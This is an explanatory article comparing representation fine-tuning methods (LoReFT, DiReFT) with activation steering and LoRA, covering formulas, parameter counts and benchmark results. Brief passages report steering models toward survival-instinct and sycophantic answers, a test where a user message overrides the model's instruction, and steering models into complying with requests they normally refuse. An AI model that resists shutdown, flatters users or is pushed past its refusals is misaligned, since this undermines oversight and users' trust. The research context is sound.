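# Representation fine-tuning and the line between steering and training a language model

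## What is the difference between steering a model and training it, and why does it matter?

Steering adds something to the vectors that a language model computes as it processes text, often without any training. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model by changing its weights. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) is a family of methods that adapt a model to a task by training small edits to those vectors, so it involves training but, like steering, leaves the model's weights unchanged. This combination matters because researchers often take success with unchanged weights as a sign that the model already had the ability, and safety evaluators need to know when that conclusion is sound.

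### Vectors, layers and weights

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, one layer after another. The vector a layer computes for a token position is called that position's hidden representation, or hidden state, at that layer. It contains from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final layer's vector at the last position by a matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

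Each layer has two parts. Attention draws on the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, which is how an early "not" can affect what the model computes at a later verb. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) writes the MLP's step as h ← h + MLP(h). Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Steering is possible because a vector added at, say, layer 10 stays in this sum unless a later layer cancels it. Every later layer receives it as part of its input, and attention can carry its effects to later positions.

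A model's weights are the numbers in the matrices that its layers multiply their inputs by. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every text. Many layers also add a fixed vector, called a bias, after the multiplication. The values a model computes as it processes an input are called activations, and they include its hidden representations. Hidden representations exist only while the model runs, and they differ with every input. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, picture the weights as a landscape of possible behaviours, with the activations determining which one occurs.

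### Three ways to change what a model does

The simplest steering vector is computed from two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the hidden representations at one layer, and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult. With the vector added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, produced text about weddings in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it.

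One pair of prompts gives a noisy direction, and later work averages over many. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer letter that displays the behaviour of interest and the other with the opposite letter. The steering vector v for a layer is the average difference between the hidden representations at the answer letter:

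v = (1/N) Σ [ h(question, answer with the behaviour) − h(question, answer without it) ]

where N is the number of pairs. The researchers then added v, or subtracted it, at every position after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of answers that express a survival instinct rose from 0.35 to 0.63 with the vector added and fell to 0.28 with it subtracted. The method did not work equally well for everything: adding the vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, moved the corresponding figure from 0.63 to 0.60, slightly the wrong way. The recipe is still current. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses the same averaged difference and adds a useful control, random vectors of the same length, which separate the effect of the direction from the effect of any disturbance of that size.

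The steering vector v is computed without training, which here means gradient descent. In gradient descent, a program measures the error on some examples, works out how a small change in each adjustable number would alter that error, changes all the numbers slightly to lower it, and repeats. Computing v requires only forward passes through the model. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a model on 1,000 of the same kind of question took ten minutes on two processors. People still decide which answers count as showing the behaviour, and both research teams tried many layers before choosing one.

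Full fine-tuning sits at the other extreme. It starts from the existing weights and lets gradient descent adjust every one of them, so that each weight matrix W becomes W' = W + ΔW. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, that means a change of 175 billion numbers for each new task. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) covers the methods that train far fewer, and the best known is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices:

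W' = W + AB

(The original paper swaps the names of the two matrices and writes BA.) If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A is 4,096 by 8 and B is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536. The shared dimension, here 8, is the rank. One of the two matrices starts at zero, so AB is also zero and training begins from the unmodified model. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, which cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

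A trained intervention edits a model's hidden representations, as steering does, but the edit is learned by gradient descent, as in fine-tuning. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention as a function that takes in a hidden representation and returns an edited one, together with the token positions and the layer where the function acts. The researchers freeze the model, so its own weights stay fixed during training. They then run it on prompts with known correct outputs and use gradient descent to adjust the numbers inside the function until those outputs become more probable. LoReFT, the strongest version in the paper, edits each representation only along a few trained directions.

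The function can be as simple as h + v, with one fixed vector v. In that case a trained intervention and a computed steering vector have the same formula and can't be told apart in the running model. They differ only in where v came from. Turner and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023, between vectors found by optimization and vectors computed directly from activations. They also likened their own vectors to "virtual bias terms". The comparison is apt, but it makes steering and training a little harder to separate cleanly, since fine-tuning can change ordinary biases too.

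Researchers classify ReFT inconsistently. Ostermann and colleagues place it in the "optimization-based" branch of steering, yet they list the absence of gradient computation among steering's practical advantages. Applying an edit or computing a difference vector requires no gradients, but finding a ReFT edit does. The ReFT paper calls the method fine-tuning and presents it as a drop-in replacement for LoRA and related methods.

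### Latent capabilities, elicitation and teaching

A latent capability is an ability that a model's existing weights support but its ordinary outputs do not show. Elicitation brings out such an ability, while teaching adds one that the model lacked. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe elicitation as making accessible the predictive structure that a model has already acquired but cannot readily use, whereas teaching has to add new structure. They propose measuring the difference in bits.

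Their paper illustrates elicitation with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which a model might correctly answer with "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". A user who wants the number may get only descriptions, and a test that accepts only numbers would then give the model a score of zero. One worked example shows the model which kind of answer the user wants, and the score jumps, although the example has taught the model no arithmetic. Similarly, a model that doesn't write "The answer is X" can fail an automatic grader on questions it can solve, but it picks up the habit quickly. A thought experiment from Hu and colleagues comes close to an example of teaching. If the new task is in a different language from the original training data, they expect that retraining the entire model could certainly beat a low-rank change.

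The distinction between elicitation and teaching doesn't match the one between steering and training, because changing a model's weights can also elicit abilities it already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts fine-tuning as a means of elicitation, alongside prompt engineering. Hu and colleagues interpret their own weight changes partly this way. In one layer of GPT-3, they found that a rank-4 change strengthened, by a factor of about 21.5, directions that were present but weak in the original weight matrix. They suggested that LoRA may amplify features that were "learned but not emphasized" in the original training. The converse possibility, that an edit to a frozen model can teach it something new, would challenge the usual interpretation of steering results.

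The distinction matters to evaluators because when a model fails a test of some dangerous task, they cannot tell from the score alone whether the ability is latent or absent. If it is latent, someone with a handful of examples and modest computing power may be able to unlock it after release. If it is absent, that person must first assemble the data and training to create it, which is a higher barrier and, as Donoway and colleagues argue, a more predictable one. *Bits That Count*, a companion study of the same measure, likewise says that a model that has dangerous knowledge but has not been given the right prompt poses a different hazard from a model without the knowledge. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

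### From a frozen model to a hidden ability

Turner and colleagues made an early form of the argument. Asking a model to think "step-by-step" raises its scores on many benchmarks. They reason that the model was already able to score higher, because the phrase adds no information about the task and does not change the model's algorithm. They call the gap between what models can do and what people know how to get them to do an "elicitation overhang", and they propose steering as a way to close some of it. For instance, a model trained on writing by eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might contain the machinery for eloquent mathematics, but there might be no prompt that produces it, because the training data never combined the two. Adding vectors might activate the machinery for both at once.

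Applied to steering, the inference runs as follows.

1. The model's weights did not change.
2. With the intervention in place, a behaviour appeared that the model had not shown before.
3. So the ability was already there.

The third step depends on the often unstated premise that whatever the researchers added could not itself have supplied the ability. This is easy to accept for the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, because the vector consists entirely of the model's own activations on two words, and two words contain no instructions for writing affectionate sentences.

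The premise is harder to accept when the intervention is trained. To adapt the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to a set of commonsense questions, *ReFT* trained 0.031% as many parameters as the model has, or about two million numbers. Gradient descent fitted them to about 170,000 questions with correct answers, in six passes. *ReFT* also used separate development data to search for good settings, including how many positions to edit and at which layers. LLaMA's weights did not change, so step 1 holds. But the examples shaped two million numbers that are now used in every answer, and those numbers may hold some of the information in the examples. The same method can also work with far less data and computing. *ReFT* trained an instruction-following version of Llama 2 with 1,000 examples in 18 minutes on a single processor. The model can be called "frozen" in both cases, despite the difference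 in the amount of training.

On one reading, it also describes LoRA. Hu and colleagues keep W fixed during training and adjust only A and B. The user can later add AB to W permanently but doesn't have to. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that a server can keep one unchanged copy of the original weights alongside many sets of A and B. Anyone who accepts step 1 for a trained edit to hidden representations but rejects it for LoRA needs a reason beyond whether the original weights are preserved.

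The evidence needed for step 3 could come from several features of a method. One is that the weights stay unchanged. Another is the number of positions the intervention edits, which a method's name doesn't indicate. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every position after the prompt, while ReFT, as Wu (2025) explains in *On representation steering*, edits tokens of the user's prompt and leaves the generated ones alone. A third is the amount of optimization, meaning the trained parameters, examples, gradient steps and search used to find the intervention. These features can vary separately. A researcher could use a million labelled examples to train one vector for one position of a frozen model, or compute a vector from two prompts and add it at every position.

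## How does representation fine-tuning work, step by step?

LoReFT, the main version of ReFT, is based on an experiment that tests what a network's hidden representations encode. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of a hidden representation with values from a second input, and observe how the output changes. LoReFT also replaces part of a hidden representation, but with values learned through training.

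### Swapping part of a representation

The experiment is called an interchange intervention, and it uses two inputs, the base and the source. Suppose each input is a pair of values, the network answers "true" only when both values are true, and a researcher guesses that one neuron stores the first value. The researcher runs the network on the base (false, true), replaces that neuron's activation with the one it has when the network runs on the source (true, true), and lets the network finish. If the guess is right, the answer should change from "false" to "true".

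*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a network where copying a single neuron gives a misleading result. The network has two neurons and always answers correctly, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. It answers "true" when the neurons' values add up to more than 1.8. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the base gives −0.34 and 0.94, and the source gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the source's first value into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network still answers "false". When the researchers undid the rotation before swapping, every swap had the predicted effect.

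A distributed interchange intervention therefore swaps values along chosen directions, which can cut across many neurons:

h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The two h's are the hidden representations of the base and the source at the same place in the network, each a list of d numbers. R is a matrix with r rows, each a direction given by d numbers. Multiplying h by R gives r numbers, one for how far h extends along each direction. The bracket is the difference between source and base along those directions. Rᵀ, R with its rows and columns exchanged, turns the r differences into a vector of d numbers that can be added to h_base.

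The rows of R are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so RRᵀ is the identity matrix. This makes the swap exact, because multiplying the edited vector by R gives R h_base + (R h_source − R h_base), which equals R h_source. The part of h_base at right angles to the rows is unchanged. The number of rows, r, is the rank of the intervention and is usually far smaller than d.

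Nobody knows the right directions in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find R by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs the researcher's hypothesis predicts. They call this distributed alignment search. In a network trained to judge whether (w = x) = (y = z), the search found directions for "w = x" and "y = z", and swaps along them had the predicted effect 100% of the time. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the search to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, and removed the need to work out by hand how many dimensions each variable occupies.

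### LoReFT: a trained target replaces the second input

*ReFT* keeps this formula but drops the source input. In place of R h_source, it computes r target numbers from the representation that is about to be edited:

LoReFT(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

W is another matrix with r rows and d columns, and b is a list of r numbers. Unlike R's rows, W's rows don't have to be orthonormal. Rh gives the representation's current values along the chosen directions, and the edit replaces them with the target values, Wh + b.

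We can see how it works with a three-number representation, h = (3, 1, 2), and a rank of 1, where R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 1, 0) and b = 0.5.

1. Rh picks out the first number of h, which is 3.
2. Wh picks out the second number, 1, so the target Wh + b is 1.5.
3. The difference between target and current value is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5.
4. Rᵀ turns this into the vector (−1.5, 0, 0), and adding it to h gives (1.5, 1, 2).

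If the first number had been 7 instead of 3, the result would still have been (1.5, 1, 2), because the edit replaces the old value along R. If instead the second number had been 4, the target would have been 4.5 and the result (4.5, 4, 2). The same trained parameters can therefore lower the first coordinate for one input and raise it for another, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount every time.

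In the interpretability experiment, training determines only the directions, and the values inserted along them come from the network's own run on a real source input. LoReFT has no source input, so training also determines the rule that produces the values. A LoReFT edit therefore need not consist of the model's own activations, unlike the "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

### DiReFT, the simpler version

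DiReFT drops both the orthonormality requirement and the subtraction of the current value, which shortens training at the cost of slightly lower scores:

DiReFT(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are both r by d, and training can set them freely. With W₁ = (0, 1, 0), W₂ = (1, 0, 0) and b = 0.5, the representation (3, 1, 2) becomes (4.5, 1, 2). The second entry plus b is 1.5, which is now added to the old first entry of 3.

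At a given rank, the LoReFT formula, which replaces, and the DiReFT formula, which adds, can express exactly the same edits. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns the DiReFT formula into the LoReFT formula. In the example, W₁ becomes (−1, 1, 0), and the result is again (1.5, 1, 2). The reverse conversion also works because any W₂ᵀ can be written as Rᵀ times a small r-by-r matrix, for some R with orthonormal rows. Gradient descent behaves differently on the two formulas, which can affect which edit it finds.

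*ReFT* describes DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden representations at certain positions. Like LoRA's AB, W₂ᵀW₁ is a product of two thin matrices. DiReFT multiplies the hidden representation by this product instead of adding it to a weight matrix, because the residual stream has no weight matrix for LoRA to modify. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) still gives both formulas in this form and treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive baseline for newer steering methods.

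### Choosing positions and layers

Besides the formula for editing a vector, an intervention specifies a layer and a set of token positions. Once that layer has computed its hidden representations, the intervention replaces those at the chosen positions, and the next layer receives the mixture of edited and unedited vectors. A ReFT method is a set of these interventions, no two of which may edit the same position at the same layer. When several layers have interventions, the h that reaches a later one already reflects the earlier edits.

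This definition is broad enough to include the steering vectors of Turner and colleagues, which apply the function h + c·a at every position of one layer, where a is the vector and c is its strength. However, the researchers consider editing only selected positions to be part of what sets ReFT apart. They conclude that RED, an earlier method that trains a scaling and a shift for each layer's hidden representations, is better classed as an adapter (a small trained component inserted into a model) because it acts at every position.

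In the paper's experiments, those positions are the first p tokens of the prompt (the prefix) and the last s tokens (the suffix). If p and s are both 2 and the prompt has ten tokens, the interventions edit positions 1, 2, 9 and 10. Editing these four positions at every layer of a 32-layer model makes 128 edited sites. A longer prompt has the same number of sites, so the extra computation stays fixed. With a short prompt, the prefix and suffix shrink so that they don't overlap. If p and s were both 7, a nine-token prompt would have a prefix of four and a suffix of five, and the interventions would edit every token.

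The edits still affect the tokens the model generates afterwards, because attention in the layers above an edit draws on the altered prompt positions. On the method's project page, Stanford's language-processing group calls it unexpected that edits to the prompt could control long answers, and suggests that getting the first few tokens into the right states may be enough.

The researchers also choose whether the edited positions in a layer share parameters. In the tied version, they all use one function, and in the untied version, different positions use different functions. The functions in different layers are always separate.

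### Training the intervention

Training uses ordinary next-token prediction on examples of the task. Each example has a prompt x and a correct answer y made up of tokens y₁ to yₘ. The loss, which is the error that gradient descent tries to reduce, is

− Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the answer tokens and p is the probability given by the model with the interventions in place. At each step, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of the answer, whatever it would have written itself. If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. It falls towards zero as both probabilities approach 1.

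To lower the loss, the training program traces the error back from the output, through the frozen layers, to each intervention, then changes only R, W and b. The frozen weights still affect the result because they determine how a given edit changes the answer. For RoBERTa, a family of smaller models used to classify text, the researchers also added and trained a classification head, which converts the last layer's vector into a choice of label. Their parameter percentages exclude the head.

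A demonstration in pyreft, the software library that Stanford NLP released with the method, shows how little training this can take. It places one rank-4 LoReFT intervention at layer 15 of Llama 2 Chat, on the last prompt token only, and trains it on ten questions with answers written in emoji. The loss is 0.90 after 20 steps and 0.0014 after 100 steps, which take 36 seconds. The model also replies in emoji to a new question, whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, which suggests that the intervention did more than memorize the ten answers.

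This result fits the "one big bet" described on the group's project page, that pretraining gives a model all its abilities and fine-tuning is more like a transfer of style. Llama 2 Chat could presumably produce emoji already, and ten examples are enough to show that the user wants them. The bet is harder to judge when the training set contains 170,000 questions, as in the commonsense experiments.

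### Counting the trained numbers

At rank r in a model of width d, LoReFT trains rd numbers for R, another rd for W and r for b, which makes 2rd + r in all. The emoji demonstration provides a check. With r = 4 and d = 4,096, the formula gives 32,772, exactly the number that the library prints. (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* gives the count as 2rn + 1, with n for the width, which is correct only at rank 1.)

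For the commonsense and arithmetic experiments, the researchers searched for good settings on LLaMA-7B, using 300 held-out arithmetic problems. They tried ranks of 8, 16, 32 and 64, several sets of layers, and from one to eleven positions at each end of the prompt. The best LoReFT settings used all 32 layers and tied parameters. At rank 8, that gives

2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 65,544 per layer

65,544 × 32 = 2,097,408 in total

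LLaMA-7B has about 6.74 billion parameters, so this count is 0.031% of the model's size, as the paper reports. Rank 16 would have doubled the count. The researchers used the same settings for the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and a width of 5,120. That gives about 3.28 million trained parameters, or 0.025%, which also matches the paper.

With tied parameters, the number of trained parameters doesn't depend on how many positions the intervention edits. Editing one prefix and one suffix position in each of the 32 layers would make 64 edited sites, and editing eleven of each would make 704, but both versions train the same 2,097,408 parameters.

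DiReFT's best settings are quite different, with rank 16, only eight layers, eleven positions at each end, and untied parameters, yet the paper also reports 0.031% for DiReFT. The figures agree if "untied" means that each layer has one function for the whole prefix and another for the whole suffix. Each function then has 131,088 parameters, and 16 of them make 2,097,408, the same total as for LoReFT. The paper formally defines the untied version as having a separate function for each of the 22 positions, but that would require about 23 million parameters. Its advice on settings supports the smaller count, since it says that tying the prefix and suffix halves the number of parameters.

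All of these numbers are ordinary weights. R and W are matrices that multiply a vector, b is a bias, and gradient descent sets all three. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) calls them an "intervention module". Like the MLP step h ← h + MLP(h), each module computes something from h and adds the result back, but its computation is purely linear. A model with LoReFT at every layer could also be described as the original network with 32 small trained layers inserted, each acting only on certain tokens.

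The library's parameter counts can hide this. For the emoji chatbot, the library reports 32,772 trainable "intervention params" and zero trainable "model params". An example on the package page, *pyreft by pyvene*, also attaches a rank-4 LoRA to one attention matrix in the same layer. The library counts LoRA's 32,768 trained numbers under "model params", which raises the stated size of the model from 6,738,415,616 to 6,738,448,384, but it leaves LoReFT's 32,772 out of that total.

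## Does it match parameter-efficient fine-tuning?

In the 2024 experiments, LoReFT matched or beat LoRA on most tests of commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding, but did worse on arithmetic. In later comparisons, the two approaches often perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the task, the model and the details of training.

### The 2024 results

*ReFT* compared its methods with others on more than 20 datasets. These are the main scores, all out of 100:

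| Test | Model | LoReFT | LoRA | Another baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, average of eight sets | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 80.8 | DoRA, 85.2 |
| Instruction following, win rate | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 81.5 | Full fine-tuning, 80.9 |
| GLUE, language understanding | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 88.1 | Full fine-tuning, 88.6 |
| Arithmetic, average of four sets | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 46.9 | Parallel adapters, 46.4 |
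| GSM8K, one of those four | LLaMA-7B | 26.0 | 37.5 | Parallel adapters, 35.3 |

The commonsense questions are multiple-choice and cover subjects such as everyday physics, social situations and school science. The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. The closest competing method to LoReFT was DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. On Llama-3 8B, LoReFT beat DoRA on all eight datasets while training about 27 times fewer parameters. On the older LLaMA-7B, it led by 2.1 points, but half of that lead came from one dataset, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending for a passage.

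For instruction following, the researchers trained Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, a collection of highly rated answers. GPT-4 then compared Llama 2's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. After LoReFT training on 1,000 examples, a 64th of the collection, Llama 2 won 81.9% of the comparisons, slightly more than with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the whole collection.

LoReFT and LoRA tie on GLUE. LoReFT's lead of 0.1 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. On one of the eight tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical, LoRA's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0. On the smaller RoBERTa-base, LoReFT scored half a point lower than LoRA.

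LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, where the model must write out its reasoning before giving an answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 11.5 points lower. The overall arithmetic gap narrowed on the 13-billion-parameter model, where LoReFT scored 49.6 and LoRA 51.1. Badly chosen settings probably don't explain the gap, because the researchers picked LoReFT's settings on held-out GSM8K problems and reused most of them for the commonsense questions, where LoReFT won. They attribute the weaker arithmetic results to the harder problems and to edits to the prompt having less effect as the answer gets longer.

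They also used arithmetic tests to find out which parts of the LoReFT formula matter. On LLaMA-7B, adding the same trained vector every time averaged 31.3. Overwriting the chosen directions with fixed values raised the average to 37.1, and the full formula, which makes the new values depend on the input, reached 42.6. Leaving out the subtraction of the old value made no real difference, at 42.9. The fixed versions train half as many parameters, which may account for some of the gap. Still, most of LoReFT's advantage over a trained steering vector on this test seems to come from adjusting the edit to the input.

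### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers trained LoReFT themselves but copied most of the scores for LoRA, DoRA and the other baselines from earlier papers. They also trained LoReFT for longer, with six passes through the commonsense data and twelve through the arithmetic data, compared with three for LoRA and DoRA.

To check whether the extra passes explained the results, the researchers retrained LoReFT with three passes and the same number of gradient steps as DoRA. LoReFT still led on commonsense, scoring 79.5 against DoRA's 78.1 on LLaMA-7B and 83.1 against 81.5 on the 13-billion-parameter model. On arithmetic, its average on LLaMA-7B fell from 42.6 to 39.3, which widened the gap to LoRA from 4.3 points to 7.6, and its GSM8K score fell from 26.0 to 21.6. The paper's discussion of the rerun mentions only the commonsense scores.

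The rerun doesn't remove every difference, since the researchers never retrained LoRA or DoRA with their own code and a comparable search for good settings. LoReFT's search may have been large, as its listed options allow 604,800 combinations, though any practical search could try only a small part of them. The comparison may also be biased against LoReFT. According to *ReFT*, much of the fine-tuning literature inflates its results by choosing settings based on test-question scores, which the ReFT researchers avoided doing.

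The paper's best-known claim, that LoReFT needs 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, has a further weakness because it compares LoReFT with LoRA at the sizes earlier papers happened to use. Showing that LoReFT makes better use of each parameter would require shrinking LoRA to the same size and checking whether its scores fell.

### AxBench: adding a concept to an answer

Most of the 2024 tests measured whether the model answered correctly. The seven ReFT researchers and one colleague then built *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a test closer to what people usually want from steering. The model must follow an ordinary instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

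For each of 500 concepts, every trained method could draw on 144 examples written by language models, half of them containing the concept. The researchers then gave the modified model ten new instructions, and another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

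score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignores the instruction scores 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For steering vectors, the researchers chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported scores on the other five.

They ran the test at two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, small open models from Google. Asking for the concept in a prompt worked best, averaging 0.894. LoReFT came next at 0.741, ahead of LoRA at 0.615. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, but only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. Steering vectors computed as an average difference, the method Panickssery and colleagues used, scored 0.239.

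The researchers also introduced ReFT-r1, a rank-1 version of ReFT that trains one vector for both detection and steering. It detects the concept by measuring how far a hidden representation extends along the vector, and steers by adding the vector at a chosen strength. ReFT-r1 averaged 0.543. It came close to prompting on one layer of the 2B model (0.633 against 0.698) but was far behind on the later layer of the 9B model (0.401 against 1.072).

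Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still far behind prompting and fine-tuning, but they count LoReFT as fine-tuning. If we instead classify methods by what they change, LoReFT, the best trained method on AxBench, belongs with the methods that edit hidden representations rather than weights.

### How far did better training close the gap?

The methods above learn from examples of the desired answer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained them on pairs instead: for the same instruction, one answer that contains the concept and one that doesn't. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), raises the probability of the answer with the concept relative to the other. With the intervention switched on, it tries to increase

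Δ = (β/|y_c|) log p(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

where x is the instruction, y_c the answer with the concept, y the ordinary answer, and |y| the number of tokens in it. The weight β is larger when the unmodified model finds the answer with the concept improbable. A matching term trains the reverse, so that applying the intervention negatively favours the ordinary answer. "Reference-free" means that the loss doesn't penalize the steered model for departing from the original one. An earlier method did, which is a handicap when the goal is an answer the original model would almost never give.

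On the AxBench concepts for Gemma-2, RePS raised the average score of a single trained vector from 0.65 to 0.72, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to prompting. On the larger Gemma-3 27B, it closed about an eighth of the gap. The next table shows those 27B scores beside the original AxBench averages. Because the models and concept sets differ, comparing methods within a column is more informative than comparing scores across columns.

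| Method | AxBench, Gemma-2 average | Gemma-3 27B, standard loss | Gemma-3 27B, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting (no training) | 0.894 | 1.547 | n/a |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.129 | 0.436 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Single trained vector | 0.026 | 1.228 | 1.269 |

The order of the trained methods reversed. LoReFT, the best of them on AxBench, nearly failed on the 27B model, while the single vector went from last place to first. Most of the vector's improvement came from changes other than the new loss. It had scored 0.026 in AxBench, and Wu and colleagues got 0.65 on the same sets of concepts with the standard loss, after varying the vector's strength during training and searching for better settings. Nearly the same kind of edit scored 25 times higher, so a method's low score may reflect how it was trained more than what it can do.

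LoReFT's collapse is harder to explain. Each combination of method and loss got the same number of tuning runs, 168 on the larger models, though the researchers think a more exhaustive search might have helped. Answer length may have contributed, because LoReFT edited only the prompt's representations and the Gemma-3 models could write up to 768 tokens, compared with 128 for the Gemma-2 models.

Prompting also lost its lead when users tried to override it. In one test, the researchers told the model to avoid a behaviour, and the user's message told it to ignore that instruction. On the 27B model, a RePS vector applied in reverse scored 0.734 for suppressing the behaviour, while the better of two prompts scored 0.275.

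### Newer comparisons with LoRA

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), who were not part of the ReFT team, compared DiReFT and LoRA in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*. They used both methods at rank 1, applied them at every token, and trained each on only ten examples per task. The tasks included translating, solving maths problems step by step and writing C++, and the prompts did not specify which task to perform.

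Over ten tasks and four models, DiReFT averaged 75.1% and LoRA 75.5%, but the gap was larger on each model. DiReFT led by 7.0 points on Llama-3.1-70B and by 2.7 on Llama-3.2-1B, while LoRA led by 9.2 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 2.0 on Qwen2.5-7B. On an eleventh task, neither method got the models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Steering along directions computed from labelled prompts did, so fine-tuning on ten examples did not fail because the models lacked the ability.

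In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison at equal size. Several of them worked on the original ReFT, and they identify a flaw in its initialization. LoRA's edit starts at zero, but LoReFT started with random values in W and R, which disturbed the model at once and wasted the first part of training on undoing the damage. They now start with W equal to R and b at zero, so Wh + b − Rh is zero and the representation is initially unchanged. After this change, a higher rank reliably improved LoReFT, which it hadn't done before.

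They made comparable fixes to DiReFT, applied its edits at every position, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Rank-8 DiReFT scored 66.9 with 2,097,408 parameters, the same number as LoReFT on LLaMA-7B. Rank-1 LoRA scored 67.0 with about 2.6 million. LoRA did no better at higher ranks, so DiReFT's small size was no advantage on this test. DiReFT's earlier weakness on GSM8K also disappeared, but the model, the starting values, the form of training and the edited positions had all changed, and any of these could be responsible.

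When the same team instead trained the model on ordinary examples from Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset, DiReFT scored higher than a LoRA of roughly similar size, averaging 52.7 to LoRA's 49.6 across three tests. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the two scored about the same, at 17.5 and 17.7. The code results were erratic. As the rank rose from 8 to 32, DiReFT's score rose from 28.1 to 51.2 while LoRA's fell from 50.0 to 25.6. With swings that large, a difference of a few points is little evidence that either method is better.

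Other evidence about ReFT's reliability is weaker than it appears. The survey by Ostermann and colleagues rates ReFT well for reliability and generalization, but the results it cites come from the original ReFT paper. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that existing activation-editing methods perform unevenly across datasets and attributes this to their dependence on hand-chosen settings. Some papers also use the name "ReFT" for a different edit. In *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), it refers to RED's scale-and-shift formula, so the paper's ReFT scores aren't evidence about LoReFT.

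### Equal scores by different routes

The main proposal of Hsu and colleagues is a new steering method, which shows how different the edits behind similar scores can be. It keeps a steering direction d fixed and trains only the rule that decides how much of it to add:

h + (c · h + b) d

This method is rank-1 DiReFT with the direction fixed instead of learned. Both adjust the strength to the input. When the researchers computed the direction d from labelled prompts, the method averaged 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B over all eleven tasks. With a random direction it reached 72.4%, more than the 65.1% they got by adding the computed direction at a constant strength. On six of the tasks, including maths and translation, random directions were competitive with computed ones.

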